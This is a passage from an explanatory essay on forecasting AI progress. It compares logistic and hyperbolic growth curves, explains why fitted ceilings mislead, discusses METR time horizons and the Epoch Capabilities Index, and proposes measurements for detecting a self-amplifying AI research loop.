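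The table also includes a hyperbola with a feedback exponent *p* of 1.05 and an initial rate of 0.9 per year. It stays within 11% of both logistic curves for four years and becomes infinite after 22 years.

| Curve | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of a thousand | 7.3 | 52 | 288 | 749 | 957 | 1,000 |
| Ceiling of a million | 7.4 | 55 | 403 | 2,970 | 21,600 | 766,000 |
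| Hyperbola | 6.6 | 53 | 541 | 7,520 | 156,000 | 5.8 billion |

A ceiling *K* affects a logistic curve only through the factor 1 − *A*/*K*. In year four, this factor lowers the growth rate by 5% if the ceiling is a thousand and by 0.005% if it is a million. Even the 5% is hard to detect unless the forecaster knows the initial rate exactly, because a curve with a ceiling of a million and an initial rate of 0.987 stays within about 2% of the curve with a ceiling of a thousand for all four years.

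### Why fitted ceilings are so unreliable

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that S-curves, or sigmoids, often fit past data very well but make poor forecasts. Early data contain a lot of information about the rate of growth but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. Even error-free data may not help. If growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half the ceiling, data from that period are consistent with any ceiling more than twice as high as the latest reading.

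They also ran a test that should have favoured the forecaster, because both the true curve and the fitted one were logistic. They estimated the ceiling from five noisy readings taken before the turning point, where growth starts to slow, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 if the forecaster already knew the growth rate. But any single estimate was far less certain than these averages, and the method allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, so estimates unrelated to the data would also have averaged about 1.

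Forecasters who fit an S-curve before the turning point usually place that point too early, close to the present, and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later as the forecast date advanced, until the real one arrived.

Early data can mislead forecasters about when growth will level off. In 1956, M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters expected an imminent peak while production kept rising. A study published in July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

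Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound. If there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early, the estimate is better treated as an upper bound. Knowing about limits from outside the data helps more than fitting the curve better. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains. Physics gives similar bounds for chips and energy, but nobody has one for learning algorithms.

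Early data may also come from an unrepresentative group. In another simulation, 10% of a population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Two epidemics with very different settings looked identical for 18 days and then diverged sharply. If AI improves first at tasks with easily checked answers, progress on those tasks may be an equally poor guide to progress on others.

### An S-curve for AI

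In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. With separate curves for base models and reasoning, the turning point for reasoning was 6 June 2026, four months after publication. The bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe would produce dates this close to the present whether or not growth was about to slow.

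The simple S-curve fits the past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the S-curve has an extra adjustable number and, unlike METR's curve, was chosen to minimise this error.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks this fit first in a list of misjudged plateaus because of how the next model performed. Below it are repeated forecasts that solar installations would level off, made while installations kept growing at the same rate. The ranking is a bit harsh, since the paper acknowledges that the data alone can't rule out either shape and doesn't claim to make a rigorous forecast.

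The post suggests expecting a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that means another seven years for AI, with a 22% chance of less than two. This is a reasonable guard against announcing a plateau too early. But the rule also implies even odds that the trend will change within seven years, and it doesn't predict whether growth would then slow down or speed up.

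### A singularity that keeps receding

Accelerating growth doesn't prove that a measure will become infinite. In Ord's example, the measure grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, but never becomes infinite. A toy calculation shows how such growth could mislead a forecaster.

In the smooth version of the example, the measure grows as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, and its growth rate is *g* = 0.1*t*. Near any given level, it behaves like a power law with *p* = 1 + 1/(0.1*t*²). If that exponent stayed constant, the time left until infinity would be

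$$\frac{1}{(p-1)g} = \frac{0.1t^2}{0.1t} = t.$$

A forecaster who measures the exponent in month three gets 2.1 and predicts a singularity in month six. By month twelve the exponent has fallen to 1.07. This is still above 1, so the forecaster still predicts a singularity, but now in month 24. The predicted date is always twice as far from the start as the date of the measurement.

Ord concludes that returns over a finite period cannot show whether growth will explode without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because the answer depends on how growth behaves at every later level. Weak feedback now can be followed by much stronger feedback later, so an exponent below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against. Near the borderline, though, tiny differences determine the outcome,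 and measurements of intelligence are rough.

### How the yardstick changes the curve

Chess ratings show how much the choice of measure can change the shape of a curve. In the Elo system, a 400-point advantage corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program starts 800 points below a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its expected score against that opponent (counting a draw as half a win) follows an S-curve.

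| Year | Elo difference | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The program's progress is a straight line in Elo, an exponential in the odds and an S-curve in the expected score. The expected score levels off only because it can't exceed 100%, while the program keeps gaining Elo at the same rate.

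Changing how progress is measured can even create a singularity. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right and, without any feedback, gains 2.5 percentage points a year. It fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after two years, once in 40 after three, and never after four. The average number of tasks per failure after *t* years is 40/(4 − *t*), a hyperbola with *p* = 2 that becomes infinite at *t* = 4.

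Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would do tasks like those in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might do the same work with much less computing power.

### The benchmarks in 2026

One widely used measure of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen roughly in a straight line, by about 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI. Another, METR's time horizon, has risen exponentially or faster. METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was about three months, and in June Anthropic estimated about four.

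These trends are compatible. Both measures use item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The ECI reports an ability score. METR's method converts ability into the time a person would need for a task, assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount whenever that time doubles. So if ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially.

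In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the assumption is not quite right. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

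Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the values on METR's plot. The plot may therefore be a better record of ability than of how long a task AI can handle. They don't dispute the exponential trend.

Steadily growing inputs should also produce a roughly straight line on the ECI. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that the index would rise by 16 to 18 points a year. This is slightly more than Epoch's figure, so the trend doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which suggests that the line may be bending upwards, but the bend alone would not show what caused it.

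METR's plot of time horizons ends with Claude Mythos, which METR added in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't be used to estimate longer horizons, so the plot can't show whether the newest models' horizons are levelling off or growing faster.

Longer tasks might not solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the link between human time and difficulty should stay the same as tasks get longer. In a toy example, suppose ability rises steadily and each year's gain normally makes the horizon eight times as long. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast with task length beyond 16 hours, the same gain makes the horizon 4,096 times as long. If it rises twice as fast, the gain makes the horizon only 2.8 times as long. The plot would appear to show an explosion in the first case and a slowdown in the second, even though AI improved at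 the same steady pace in both.

The strength of the feedback loop depends less on the scale used to measure capability. If every ECI point counted as two, then in the condition used by Cunningham and colleagues, the measured effect of efficiency on capability would double and the effect of each capability point on research effort would halve, so their product would stay the same. The loop's strength is therefore a better thing to measure than the slope of a benchmark.

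### What would be more informative

Burtsev argues that the speed of growth alone can't show whether a self-amplifying loop exists. Outside inputs can drive fast progress without a loop, and amplification may be too slow to notice while the reproduction number *R* is just above 1. A toy calculation with Burtsev's equations assumes that *R* is 1.1, that improvements take six months to affect research, and that growing difficulty cuts research productivity by 39% a year at the current pace. An extra gain then grows by only about 4% a year, and no benchmark is precise enough to show that.

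Burtsev instead recommends estimating, over successive development cycles, how much each gain speeds up research and how much harder further progress becomes.

Generation times would help show how much further the loop can speed up. If successive rounds take 12, 8 and 5 months, they may still get much shorter. If they take 6, 5.8 and 5.7 months, they are probably near their minimum length, even if capability is rising just as steeply. Release dates are a poor substitute, because a laboratory can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

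Measuring research speed with and without AI would show the feedback more directly, but the existing figures are hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 study that found AI made engineers less productive. They also report that in laboratories' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging.

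How a laboratory splits its spending between people, experiments and AI workers would show which inputs it considers most useful. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for internal coding a hundredfold, but this doesn't show the split, since the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

Gains at fixed computing power would be the measure closest to the definition of self-sustaining acceleration. A laboratory could regularly train a model to the same standard using its latest methods, and report how much computing this takes. If the savings came faster and faster while the laboratory's research staff and their supply of chips stayed the same, extra staff or chips couldn't explain the acceleration. The test would have to cover several model sizes, because some algorithms help mainly in large training runs.

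The table shows what was public by late 2026, based mainly on the disclosures and estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Measurement | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Generation times | No laboratory figures in their collection | The time from the start of work on one model until that model helps to build the next |
| Research speed with and without AI | Anthropic's staff polls and code counts; test results from Anthropic and OpenAI; METR's partly redacted review of Anthropic | Randomised trials covering whole research projects |
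| Split of spending | OpenAI's figure for growth in coding compute; outside estimates of how much compute goes to experiments | The shares for staff, experiments and AI workers, and how they change |
| Gains at fixed computing power | Anthropic's speed-ups on a small training task; outside estimates of algorithmic progress | Training compute for models since 2024, and efficiency at several scales |

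Anthropic has disclosed more than OpenAI about research speed, though OpenAI has given the more useful hint about spending. For Chinese companies, Cunningham and colleagues rely on outside estimates, some of them based on public filings.

Even with complete figures, it would take more than one round to tell whether the gain per round is rising or falling. If a round takes a year, three more would last until late 2029. If it takes three months, the same evidence would be available within a year, but three new generations of AI would already be in use.
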